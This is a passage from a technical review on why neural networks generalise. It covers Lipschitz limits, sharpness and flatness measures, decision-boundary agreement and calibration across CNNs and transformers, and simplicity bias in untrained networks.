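A more direct way to make a function smooth is to limit its Lipschitz constant. Rosca and colleagues show that this can make a network fit its data badly, using a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points. A four-layer network fitted the crescents well without a limit but badly with a limit of 1. Raising the limit to 10, or multiplying the coordinates of the points by a constant, gave a much better fit.

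Dividing all the logits by 10 makes a network ten times less steep without moving its boundary. The limit probably still matters because of the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient with respect to an example's logit margin m has size 1 / (1 + exp(m)). Under a limit of 1, an example's logit margin cannot exceed its distance from the boundary. The table compares the gradient sizes for two examples whose margins are as large as each limit allows.

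| Limit on the Lipschitz constant | Pull of an example 0.2 from the boundary | Pull of an example 1 from the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.00005 |

With a limit of 10, the nearby example dominates, and training bends the boundary around it. With a limit of 1, distant examples have more than half as much influence on training as nearby ones. Training then fits the boundary to most of the points and may leave some of those near it on the wrong side.

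The method of imposing the limit also matters. Spectral normalisation divides each layer's weights by their spectral norm, so no layer can stretch distances by more than a factor of 1 anywhere in the input space. This makes the network smooth even where there are no data, and it prevents a steeper layer from being offset by a flatter one. A penalty on the slope near the training points made the function smooth there and still let the network fit the crescents.

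When training a network to be smoother improves its performance, the smoothness itself may not be the cause. Rosca found that smoothness regularisation improved the performance of reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error, but that changing the optimiser alone could produce the same improvement.

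## Is a flat loss landscape the same thing as a smooth decision surface?

A network can have a flat loss landscape without a smooth decision surface, and vice versa. Several results connect the two properties, but the connections depend on the scale of the network's weights and on its confidence. This dependence helps explain why sharpness predicts generalisation in some collections of networks but not in others.

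### Why the two might go together

Changing a classifier's weights slightly shifts its decision boundary. The network still classifies every training example correctly if the boundary is far from all of them, but if the boundary passes close to one, the same shift can cause an error and raise the loss. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, give this as one of two theoretical reasons to expect flat minima to generalise. A minimum is a point where no small change to the weights lowers the training loss. The second reason is that one can round the weights at a flat minimum without harm, so the network has a shorter description and is in that sense simpler.

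For a linear classifier, tolerance to weight changes and tolerance to input changes are closely related. In the first worked example, F = 0.3x₁ + 0.4x₂ − 0.5 equals 2 at the point (3, 4), and the input must move at least 4 to reach the boundary. The input vector has length 5, so the weight vector must change by at least 2 / 5 = 0.4 to bring the boundary to the point. The input change is 80% of the input vector's length of 5, and the weight change is 80% of the weight vector's length of 0.5. The percentages match because, apart from the constant, F depends on the weights and the input only through their product.

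Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* that this argument oversimplifies deep networks, where a change to the input passes through many nonlinear layers.

### How weight gradients limit input gradients

Part of the symmetry survives in deep networks, as Gamba and colleagues proved in their 2023 study of double descent. The first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix θ¹. Let g be the gradient of the network's output with respect to the result of that multiplication. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to θ¹ has size ‖g‖ · ‖x‖, and the gradient with respect to x has size at most ‖g‖ · ‖θ¹‖. Both contain g, so if the output reacts weakly to the first layer's weights, it can't react strongly to the input unless θ¹ is large. Averaging over the training set gives

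(x_min² / ‖θ¹‖²) · average of ‖∇ₓf‖² ≤ average of ‖∇_θ f‖²

The terms are:

- **‖∇ₓf‖** is the slope of the logits with respect to the input. Its root mean square over the training set is the empirical Lipschitz constant described earlier.
- **‖∇_θ f‖** is the slope of the logits with respect to all the weights. It is at least as large as the slope with respect to the first layer's weights alone.
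- **‖θ¹‖** is the spectral norm of the first layer.
- **x_min** is the length of the shortest training input.

By the inequality, a small weight gradient forces a small input gradient, but the weight gradient can be large even when the input gradient is small.

For squared error, when the network fits its data almost exactly, the average squared weight gradient on the right-hand side is approximately the trace of the Hessian, a measure of sharpness that sums the loss's curvatures in all directions. Low sharpness then limits the slope of the output at the training inputs, for a given θ¹. With cross-entropy, curvature also depends on confidence, and the logits can get steeper while the loss gets flatter.

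Gamba and colleagues also derived a version of the bound for the slope of the loss with respect to the input. For squared error near a minimum, the right-hand side becomes 2 · L_max · tr(H), where L_max is the largest loss on any training example and tr(H) is the trace of the Hessian. If every training example has almost no loss, this bound is close to zero even when the minimum is sharp, so it is of little use for studying networks that fit their data perfectly. It also doesn't cover the networks in their experiments, which they trained with cross-entropy.

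These results concern slopes at the training inputs. They don't limit how strongly the boundary bends or how many fragments the decision regions form.

### The steepest directions of the loss move the boundary

The Hessian's eigenvectors give a more direct link to the boundary. Each eigenvector is a direction in the space of weights, and its eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss in that direction. In trained classifiers, a few eigenvalues, roughly one per class, are usually much larger than the rest.

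Sabanayagam, Behrens and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary*, studied how these few directions affect the network. For any input, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the network's own prediction as the label, and measured the cosine of the angle between this gradient and each eigenvector. The cosine is 1 or −1 when the two lie along the same line.

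Their simplest network separated five points on a line into two classes, with a decision boundary in two places. The Hessian had two outlying eigenvalues. For inputs near the right-hand boundary, the gradients lined up with the top eigenvector, and the cosine between them flipped from −1 to 1 as the input crossed the boundary. For inputs near the left-hand boundary, the gradients lined up with the second eigenvector. The sign flips because moving a boundary lowers the loss for inputs on one side and raises it for those on the other. Changing the weights along one of these eigenvectors therefore moves one piece of the boundary.

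More complicated boundaries involved more eigenvectors. On a two-dimensional problem with three classes, ordinary training gave two outlying eigenvalues. When the researchers started training from weights that fitted random labels, they got a much more convoluted final boundary and more outliers. They propose measuring how simple a boundary is by counting the eigenvectors that line up with the training gradients.

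The researchers computed the Hessian exactly, which limited them to networks of about 100,000 weights and to small problems: two-dimensional toy data, iris flower measurements, and three of the MNIST digits. The measure also relies on the assumption that simpler boundaries generalise better, and the evidence for that is mixed.

### The rescaling objection

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed how the rescaling of ReLU layers described earlier changes sharpness. In a network with one hidden layer, multiplying the first layer's weights by α and dividing the second layer's by α leaves the outputs unchanged, but it divides the Hessian's entries for the first layer by α² and multiplies those for the second layer by α².

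The smallest example is a network with one input, one hidden unit and output v · max(0, wx). Suppose the only training point is x = 1 with correct output 6, and the loss is half the squared error. Every pair of positive w and v whose product is 6 fits this point exactly and gives the same function. At each of these minima, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is w² + v².

| w | v | Slope of the output | Sharpness | Upper limit on the slope from the gradient inequality |
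|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.45 | 2.45 | 6 | 12 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 13 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 6 | 400 | 400 |
| 0.2 | 30 | 6 | 900 | 6.0 |

Sharpness ranges from 12 upwards without limit, although the function never changes. The sharpest version in the table gives the tightest bound on the slope, because its first layer has the smallest weight. The gradient inequality holds in every row, but we cannot conclude from it that a flatter network is smoother without also comparing the first layers.

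Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum of such a network with a non-zero Hessian has equivalent versions with arbitrarily large Hessian eigenvalues. They also considered an older definition of flatness, the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays nearly constant. Rescaling can move a small box of weights from this region to infinitely many non-overlapping places within it, so the volume is infinite for every minimum and cannot distinguish between them.

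The objection shows that raw sharpness is not a property of the function a network computes, but it doesn't show that training produces the versions with lopsided layers. If a training method usually leaves the layers in a similar balance, raw sharpness could still correlate with generalisation among the networks it produces.

### Measuring sharpness relative to the weights

The usual reply is to measure each weight change relative to the weight's size. Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, is the largest rise in loss when each weight can change by up to a fixed fraction of its own value. In every row of the table, raising w and v by 10% raises the output from 6 to 7.26 and the loss from 0 to 0.79, so all four versions are equally sharp by this measure.

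Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, instead combined one layer's curvature with the size of its weights. A simplified version multiplies the trace of the layer's Hessian by the squared length of its weights, which for the output weight v gives v² · w² = 36 in every row. They also identified conditions under which flatness implies a small generalisation gap, including that the training data represent the true distribution well.

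Neither reply removes the effect of confidence. For the last layer of a classifier trained with cross-entropy, Walter and colleagues derived the simplified measure exactly:

relative sharpness = ‖w‖² · Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) · ‖φ‖²

Here w is the last layer's weight matrix, pⱼ is the probability of class j, and φ is the layer's input feature vector. The middle factor is largest when the network is uncertain and approaches 0 as one probability approaches 1. This is also why calibration error and sharpness can fall together late in training.

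In the two-class example at the start of this section, the corresponding measure is 0.5² · 0.105 · 5² = 0.66 at the point (3, 4). Tripling the weights multiplies the first factor by 9 but divides the second by more than 40, so the measure falls to 0.14 even though the boundary has not moved. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) note in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* that adaptive sharpness has the same weakness, since it keeps falling towards zero as the logits of a perfectly fitted network grow. One remedy is to divide each input's logits by their standard deviation across classes before measuring sharpness.

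### Confidently wrong inputs sit in flat regions

The middle factor does not depend on which class is correct. With two classes, it is 0.5 at the decision boundary and about 0.02 when the network gives either class a probability of 0.99, so a confident mistake has the same low curvature as a confident correct answer.

Walter and colleagues observed this by following PGD attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. As an attack moved an image towards the boundary, relative sharpness at the image rose and peaked where the prediction changed. It then fell almost to zero while the loss kept rising. They call the flat region on the wrong side of the boundary the "uncanny valley".

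In another experiment, the researchers multiplied the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50, which changes the sharpness of the loss landscape but none of the predictions. They then tracked the loss along the paths of a weak adversarial attack. With large factors, the loss stayed almost constant at first and then rose sharply. The flatter networks had a more stable loss near each image, even though the decision boundary had not moved.

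Within one network, however, images with lower sharpness did have wider regions of nearly constant loss around them. Walter and colleagues also proved that flatness gives some protection. If an input moves by δ, the main term in their limit on the rise in loss is

(δ² L² / 2r²) · relative sharpness

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the layers that compute the features and r is a lower limit on the length of the feature vector. Relative sharpness describes only the last layer, so the limit also requires the earlier layers to be smooth in input space. It applies near the inputs at which one measures sharpness, and the distance over which it guarantees a small rise in loss stays finite even when relative sharpness is zero.

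### How well sharpness predicts test error

Jiang and colleagues compared about 40 measures on convolutional networks of different depths trained on small images, and scaled sharpness did best. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared networks only with others of the same architecture, and they included large transformers. They measured the correlation between adaptive sharpness and test error, which should be strongly positive if flatter networks generalise better.

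| Networks | What differed between them | Correlation (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers, ImageNet | Weight decay, dropout, image alterations, step size | Near zero or negative |
| 50 BERT language models, sentence pairs | Random seed only | At most 0.04 |
| ResNet-18s, CIFAR-10 | Step size, SAM, image alterations | 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the measure |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | Same as for the ResNets | −0.68 without normalised logits |

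For each of the last two rows, the researchers trained 200 networks and kept those with at most 1% training error, so that a poor fit to the training data could not explain the result. Among ResNets trained on images altered in the same way, sharpness correlated strongly with test error. The correlation did not hold when they pooled groups trained on differently altered images. Among the vision transformers, it was not strong even within groups.

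The 50 language models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test sentences but differed widely on a harder test, with error rates from 45% to 95% on one part of it. Sharpness did not distinguish the models that did well on the harder test from those that did badly.

The researchers also studied 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions. Most of these versions had been trained further on ImageNet with varying settings. Flatter versions did consistently worse on sketches, artistic renditions and unusually hard photographs. Large step sizes gave flatter solutions but also erased more of the useful features CLIP had learned from its much larger original data set. The step size can therefore link flatness to better generalisation in one setting and worse generalisation in another.

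A simple model suggests that the right definition of sharpness depends on the data. A diagonal linear network multiplies each input number by a product of two weights, βᵢ. With suitable scaling, its average-case sharpness is the sum of the |βᵢ| and its worst-case sharpness is the largest |βᵢ|. The solution (2, 0, 0) is therefore flatter on average than (1, 1, 1), with a sharpness of 2 against 3, but sharper in the worst case, with 2 against 1. The first kind of solution tends to be better if only a few inputs matter, and the second if all of them matter equally.

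Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, reached a similar conclusion for two-layer ReLU networks. They proved that flatness implies generalisation in some settings, but in others some of the flattest networks generalised badly. In some of these latter settings, though not all, algorithms that minimise sharpness still found networks that generalised well, so their success must sometimes have another cause.

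In more recent work, the link between flatness and generalisation also depends on which networks are compared. Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026) adapted relative flatness to convolutional networks that average their features over the image before the last layer, in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*. They trained 84 ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with different optimisers, step sizes and batch sizes. Sharper networks tended to have a larger gap between validation and training loss, with a linear correlation of 0.58 and a rank correlation of 0.76. The linear correlation was 0.49 for DenseNet-121, another convolutional design, and only 0.08 for VGG-16. Part of the ResNet result may reflect the optimiser, since SGD with momentum gave both flatter solutions and smaller gaps than AdamW.

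They also trained 20 networks in each of four groups, three with different alterations to the training images and one with none. Within each group, sharper networks again had larger gaps, with rank correlations between 0.58 and 0.73. Between groups, the relationship reversed. The networks trained without alterations had the lowest relative sharpness, 2.51, and the lowest test accuracy, 73.5%. The other three groups had relative sharpness between 4.33 and 5.04 and test accuracy between 80.6% and 82.2%.

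Their theoretical upper bound on the gap contains the factor n^(−2/(4 + m)), where n is the number of training examples and m is the number of features. With 50,000 images and the 512 features of a ResNet-18, this factor is 0.96, so more data barely tightens the bound.

The size of the training set can also reverse the relationship between flatness and generalisation. Fan and colleagues trained networks on different shares of MNIST and CIFAR-10, then measured all of them on the loss landscape of a small subset. Starting from each network's weights, they moved in 500 random directions, scaled to the size of the weights, until the loss reached 0.1. They used these distances to estimate the volume of the surrounding low-loss region. Networks trained only on the small subset had the largest regions and the worst test accuracy, while those trained on more data had much smaller regions and generalised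 far better. A decision boundary can be far from a few training images and still misclassify new ones.

Flatness was more informative when the correctly labelled data stayed the same. Adding mislabelled images to the training set usually gave networks with smaller low-loss regions on the original images. Among networks trained with different batch sizes, those with larger low-loss regions tended to be more accurate.

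### What makes a trained network flat or sharp

Sharpness often tracks training settings such as the step size. Gradient descent with step size η can settle only at minima whose sharpness is at most about 2/η, because at sharper ones each step overshoots by more than the last. In *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2025) trained networks to the same loss with many step sizes and found a sudden change at a critical step size of 2/s, where s is the highest sharpness that training with infinitely small steps would reach.

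Below the critical step size, the final sharpness and the size of the weights barely depended on the step size. Above it, sharpness scaled inversely with the step size, while the weights grew as the step size increased. This held for fully connected, convolutional and residual networks and for a vision transformer. Large steps therefore lead to flatter solutions with larger weights. The theorems that link gradient descent to large margins apply to the small-step regime.

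The smallest weights never gave the lowest test error. Test error was lowest at an intermediate step size in some settings, such as MNIST with squared error, but did not follow this U-shape in others, such as CIFAR-10 with squared error.

Matveev and colleagues explain the U-shape with a model that predicts w₁²x₁ + w₂²x₂ + … and trains on a single example. Suppose there are two inputs, the true rule is x₁ + x₂, and the example is (1, 2) with output 3. All three solutions below fit this example exactly. The last column gives each solution's expected squared error on new inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution.

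| Solution | w₁² | w₂² | Sum of squared weights | Sharpness | Error on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest weights | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 24 | 1.25 |
| True rule | 1 | 1 | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| Lowest sharpness | 3 | 0 | 3 | 12 | 5 |

With a step size of 0.09, gradient descent cannot settle where sharpness exceeds 22, so it cannot settle at the solution with the smallest weights but can still settle at the true rule. A step size of 0.12 excludes the true rule as well. The best solution is neither the flattest nor the one with the smallest weights. But in a similarly simple classification model, the flattest solution generalised better than the one with the smallest weights.

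Training on random batches also affects which solution a network reaches. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) solved a model in which a deep linear network learns a linear rule with several outputs from noisy labels. They build on earlier results that SGD with small steps behaves as if it minimises the loss plus a small multiple of the average squared batch gradient. Among solutions that fit equally well, SGD therefore favours those where the gradient varies least between batches.

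Near a good fit, both sharpness and this fluctuation are sums over the outputs. Xu and colleagues measure sharpness by the trace of the Hessian, where each term is the squared gradient of one output with respect to the weights. In the fluctuation, each term is also multiplied by the variance of that output's label noise. If every output is equally noisy, the two sums are proportional and SGD finds the flattest solution. If one output is noisier, SGD reduces that output's gradient even when this enlarges the others, so the solution is sharper than necessary. For a very deep network with two outputs, one of which has label noise with ten times the standard deviation of the other's, their formula gives a solution about three times as sharp as the flattest one.

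Uneven noise also led to sharper solutions in their experiments with ReLU networks, recurrent networks and transformers, including some trained with cross-entropy. In the linear model, the sharpening stopped when they switched from random batches to the full training set.

If the training inputs vary in every direction, all the best-fitting solutions in the linear model compute the same function, so the model makes the same predictions whether SGD ends at a flat solution or a sharp one.

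## How differently do architectures divide up the input space?

Two deep networks with different architectures can fit the same images and still assign different classes to the inputs in between. Convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 divide those inputs in much the same way, whereas fully connected networks and vision transformers divide them differently. Convolutional networks and transformers also seem to differ in calibration, but much of that gap depends on how researchers train and test them.

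### Measuring agreement between networks

Somepalli and colleagues, who plotted decision regions on planes through three images, also measured how far the regions of two networks coincide. Their reproducibility score is

R(θ₁, θ₂) = average over planes of (points where both networks predict the same class) / (all points on the plane)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two networks. The researchers used 500 planes, each through three random training images, and 2,500 points per plane, or 1.25 million inputs per network. If two networks agree on 2,000 of the 2,500 points, that plane contributes 0.80 to the average. The score is the fraction of points on which the networks agree, although the researchers liken it to "intersection over union". In this example, the intersection over union of the two sets of labelled points would be 2,000 / 3,000, or 0.67.

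The score is close to one minus the variability that Lei and colleagues measured, except that it covers mixtures of training images instead of new images. Any network that fits the three images should assign each image's class to most points near it, so even very different architectures will agree on part of each plane.

Somepalli and colleagues trained nine networks five times each on CIFAR-10 and compared them. The six convolutional networks were ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and three WideResNets of increasing width. The others were a fully connected network with five hidden layers, a vision transformer, and an MLP-Mixer, which cuts an image into patches as a vision transformer does but combines them with fully connected layers.

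- **Convolutional networks** had very similar regions.
- **The fully connected network, the transformer and the MLP-Mixer** differed from the convolutional networks and from each other. On one plane, the transformer and the MLP-Mixer both had a region for cars that the convolutional networks lacked.
- **Skip connections** barely altered the regions. VGG-19 has none, and its regions resembled those of ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, although its scores between runs were slightly lower.
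- **Width** went with reproducibility, and the widest WideResNet had the highest score of all.
- **Fragmentation** was greatest in the fully connected network.

Far from the data, each network made almost the same prediction everywhere, but that prediction depended on the architecture. DenseNet-121 classified images of random pixels as birds, and the transformer classified them as frogs or cars.

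The regions also depend on how a network is trained. In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a trained teacher network instead of learning only from the labels. In almost every pairing, the student's regions were closer to the teacher's than those of a network with the student's architecture and starting weights but ordinary training. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images with blended labels, had a smaller effect. The similarity score between networks trained with and without it was 0.77 for ResNet-18 and 0.81 for the transformer, roughly the same as between two ordinary runs of each network.

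### Reproducible regions and accurate predictions

The researchers repeated the measurement with three optimisers, after tuning the step size for each combination. The table gives the reproducibility between runs of the same network and the test accuracy, both in percent.

| Network | Reproducibility: Adam | SGD | SGD with SAM | Accuracy: Adam | SGD | SGD with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.8 | 83.7 | 87.2 | 93.0 | 95.3 | 95.7 |
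| VGG-19 | 81.2 | 80.9 | 84.2 | 92.9 | 93.1 | 93.9 |
| MLP-Mixer | 67.8 | 66.5 | 68.1 | 82.2 | 82.0 | 82.2 |
| Vision transformer | 69.6 | 75.1 | 75.2 | 70.9 | 75.5 | 74.7 |

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) gave the most reproducible regions for every network. It also gave the two convolutional networks their best accuracy, but the transformer was slightly more accurate with plain SGD. The architectures with more reproducible regions were not always more accurate. With SGD, the MLP-Mixer was 6.5 points more accurate than the transformer, but its reproducibility score was 8.6 points lower. Somepalli and colleagues say that SGD gives more reproducible regions than Adam, but their figures support this only for ResNet-18 and the transformer.

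They conclude that ResNet-18 and the transformer "make similar predictions on test data" while drawing very different boundaries. But they report that, with SGD, ResNet-18 classified 95.3% of test images correctly and the transformer 75.5%, so the two models must have disagreed on at least 19.8% of the images. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of architecture on the boundary from the effect of lower accuracy. The fully connected network has the same problem, since such networks do badly on CIFAR-10.

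The transformer's accuracy was probably low because it had only six layers and the researchers trained it from scratch on 50,000 small images. Transformers in practical use usually start from weights pretrained on millions of images. A pretrained transformer might have regions much closer to those of a convolutional network, but the researchers didn't test this.

### Calibration by architecture

In 2021, Minderer and colleagues tested 180 image classifiers from 16 families on ImageNet and found that networks without convolutions were among the best calibrated. At any given accuracy, vision transformers had a lower ECE than BiT, a family of ResNets pretrained on large labelled collections.

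The researchers looked for other explanations for the gap. Within most families, larger networks were more accurate but slightly less well calibrated, so changing the size of a BiT network could not give it a transformer's combination of accuracy and calibration. The amount of pretraining data made little difference to calibration. After temperature scaling, a BiT ResNet-50 had an ECE of 0.0185 when pretrained on 1.3 million images, 0.0182 on 12.8 million and 0.0185 on 300 million. Minderer and colleagues concluded that architecture is probably a major influence, but they reached this conclusion by elimination and did not rule out other parts of the training recipe, such as regularisation.

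Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, found that neither convolutional networks nor transformers were clearly more robust. They compared 13 networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, and then trained further on the usual 1,000 classes. These included ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows its training recipe and many design details from transformers, and Swin, a transformer whose patches exchange information only within small windows. The table compares pairs of networks with nearly equal accuracy.

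| Network | Type | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R152x2 | Convolutional | 78.0% | 6.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 78.0% | 1.4% |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 84.7% | 8.4% |
| ViT-L/16 | Transformer | 84.4% | 1.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | 85.5% | 2.9% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 85.8% | 5.5% |

The transformer is much better calibrated in the top pair, which matches the older result, but the convolutional network is better calibrated in the bottom pair. The largest gap is between two transformers, so whether a network uses convolutions or attention (how a transformer's patches exchange information) does not determine its calibration.

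Details of the test can matter as much as the architecture. Pinto and colleagues raised BiT-R152x2's accuracy from 78.0% to 84.2% and lowered its ECE from 6.4% to 3.0% by preparing the same test images differently. Minderer and colleagues found that the number of bins used to compute ECE can reverse the relationship between accuracy and ECE among BiT networks.

More recent networks tend to be underconfident, unlike the overconfident ResNets of 2017. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer networks (ConvNeXt and the transformers BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (ResNet-50 and the transformers ViT and Swin). On ImageNet, the newer networks were more accurate but less well calibrated, because they were underconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, against 81.8% and 0.038 for ViT. Temperature scaling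 reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for ViT, so ConvNeXt became better calibrated than ViT.

The groups differ by generation rather than architecture, since each contains one convolutional network and two transformers. On unfamiliar images from a newly collected ImageNet test set, ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older networks and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones. Unfamiliar images raise a network's confidence relative to its accuracy, which worsens overconfidence but offsets underconfidence.

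Pinto and colleagues measured an ECE of 2.9% for ConvNeXt-B, whereas Hekler and colleagues later measured 9.4%. Both groups took the network from the same software library, with similar pretraining. The number of bins probably doesn't explain the difference, because Hekler and colleagues found the same pattern with 15, 25 and 50 bins. The two groups may have used different trained versions of the network or prepared the images differently. Either way, a ranking of architectures by ECE can change when another group repeats the measurement.

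On medical images, the comparison between ConvNeXt and ViT gave the opposite result. Hekler and colleagues took ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and BEiT networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on four data sets: 780 breast ultrasound images, 5,586 chest X-rays, 10,015 photographs of skin lesions and 109,309 retinal scans. On all four, the convolutional networks (ResNet and ConvNeXt) were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers (ViT and BEiT). The researchers suggest that convolutions suit images in which the diagnosis depends on small local patterns.

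On these data sets, the less accurate networks were also less well calibrated, the opposite of what the researchers had found on ImageNet. They infer that the newer networks' behaviour on ImageNet comes from extensive pretraining on similar images rather than the networks' design. They did not vary architecture, pretraining and regularisation separately, so they cannot say how much each contributes.

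### What it means to match the training

One way to isolate the effect of architecture is to compare two networks matched in size, accuracy and training recipe. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) compares DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million weights and 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 that has about 25 million weights and 76.9% accuracy. The transformer performed better on images unlike the training data. According to the paper, this advantage came mainly from its attention-based design, and training choices had only slight effects.

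Pinto and colleagues object that this kind of matching handicaps the transformer. To match the training recipes, the earlier study cut DeiT's training from 300 epochs to 100 and removed some of its image alterations and regularisation, which made it considerably less accurate than it could be. Pinto and colleagues instead trained each network with its own best recipe and matched only the pretraining data. In this comparison, convolutional networks did about as well as transformers on unfamiliar images. On a set of photographs chosen because they fool a ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-XL classified 61.1% correctly, Swin-L 59.5% and ViT-L/16 47.1%.

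Researchers can train every architecture with the same recipe so that only the architecture differs, but the result then depends on the recipe they choose. If they instead use a separate recipe for each architecture, they can see what each one can achieve, but ConvNeXt's success may come from its design, its training or both.

Pinto and colleagues also found that convolutional networks and transformers can both ignore a photograph when a digit beside it identifies the class equally well. They joined a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph so that either half was enough to identify the class. For example, a 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck. After training, they replaced one half at random. With random photographs, accuracy stayed between 95.7% and 100% for all 13 networks. With random digits, it fell to between 48% and 53%, about what guessing between two classes gives. Changing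 the photograph therefore almost never moved an input across the decision boundary, although changing the digit could.

### How the output responds near an image

Calibration and region maps don't show how steep or curved the function is near an image. Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, measured how far one can move from an image before the input Jacobian stops predicting the network's response. They studied image encoders, which turn an image into a list of features that a classifier can use.

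For each of 1,000 ImageNet images, they changed the pixels in 2,048 random directions by increasing amounts. They recorded the distance at which the actual change in the features first differed from the change the Jacobian predicts by more than 10% in size or by more than a set amount in direction. They report this distance in grey levels, the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

A ResNet-50, a small ConvNeXt and a small vision transformer, all trained on labelled images, had typical distances between 0.12 and 0.16 grey levels. Two transformers trained in other ways differed much more, with a distance of 0.05 for CLIP, trained on images with captions, and 0.31 for DINOv2, trained on images without labels. Some of that gap may come from their different sizes, but none of it can come from the difference between convolutions and attention, since both are transformers. Paiton and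 colleagues likewise found that training method affected the boundary more than architecture did, though all their networks were convolutional.

Training can also remove a difference that the architecture creates. In ResNets with random starting weights, doubling the depth roughly halved the distance at which the network departed from its linear prediction. After training on CIFAR-10, this distance was nearly the same at every depth.

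These distances limit what a comparison of Jacobian norms can show. For six of the seven main encoders, the typical distance was smaller than the error from rounding pixel values to whole grey levels, about 0.29. The output of an architecture with a lower Jacobian norm changes less steeply at the image itself, but its decision boundary may be no farther away. DeepFool, which relies on the same linear approximation, also tended to need more steps where the distance was shorter.

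Older work reports a clearer contrast between convolutional networks and transformers. In *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2022) moved images in a straight line through input space and tracked the output of the second-to-last layer. This output moved fairly straight in convolutional networks, but followed a curved path for some images in transformers. The researchers argue that the boundary is close to these images but hard to find, because an attack that aims straight at it drifts off course. They think this explains why transformers resist attacks and are underconfident.

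The curvature may still matter over longer distances, but Szymkowiak and colleagues show that convolutional networks also leave the linear range almost immediately. Underconfidence is not unique to transformers either, since Hekler and colleagues found it in ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. If Kim and colleagues are right about the hidden boundary, gradient-based attacks will overestimate the input margins of transformers. A transformer could then have a larger measured margin than an equally accurate convolutional network even if its boundary is no farther from the data.

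## Why do some architectures generalise better than others?

In *Scaling MLPs* (Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann, 2023), the best fully connected network without extra training images reached 75.4% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.2% for a ResNet-18. Zhang and colleagues showed that both kinds of network can fit even random labels, so capacity does not explain the difference. Researchers have looked for the cause in the functions that untrained networks tend to compute, the optimiser, the match between a network's design and its data, the loss landscape, and the training data and recipe.

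### Untrained networks already favour simple functions

Every setting of a network's weights defines a function from inputs to outputs, and many settings define the same function. If simple functions have far more settings than complicated ones, even weights picked at random from those that fit the training data will probably define a simple function. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) tested this idea in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, using a network small enough to count its functions.

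The network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. Its 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs can be labelled in 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, ways. The researchers sampled up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often each labelling appeared. The r-th most common labelling had a probability close to 1 / (r · ln 2¹²⁸), so the most common one appeared about once in 89 samples. If all labellings were equally likely, it would appear about once in 3 × 10³⁸ samples.

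The common labellings were all simple, in the sense that a compression program could describe them briefly. This agrees with a general result about random inputs to simple maps, which says that the probability of a function f is at most

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) approximates the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b do not depend on f. The formula only sets an upper limit, so a simple function can still be rare.

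Valle Pérez and colleagues also derived a limit on test error. Let P(U) be the probability that a network with random weights fits all m training examples. If training picks at random among the networks that fit, their expected error ε satisfies the following with probability at least 1 − δ:

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1)

With 1,001 examples and δ = 0.05, the error is at most 10.5% if a random network fits the examples with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰. If there are two classes and the labels are random, that probability is typically about 2⁻¹⁰⁰¹ and the limit rises to 51%, which is no better than guessing. On this account, one architecture generalises better than another because its random networks are more likely to fit the true labels.

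Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a related result for networks with continuous weights. They suppose that a small ReLU network of width w and depth d can fit the data, and that a learner picks a larger network, of width W and depth D, uniformly at random from all those that fit. The large network can contain the small one if the connections from its spare units to the w working units are close to zero. In each layer, this constrains only the roughly wW connections into the working units, leaving the connections into the spare units free. The learner's error is then at most about wdWD / n for n training examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. With w = 10, d = 2, W = 1,000 and D = 10, wdWD is 200,000, while the large network has about 9 million weights.

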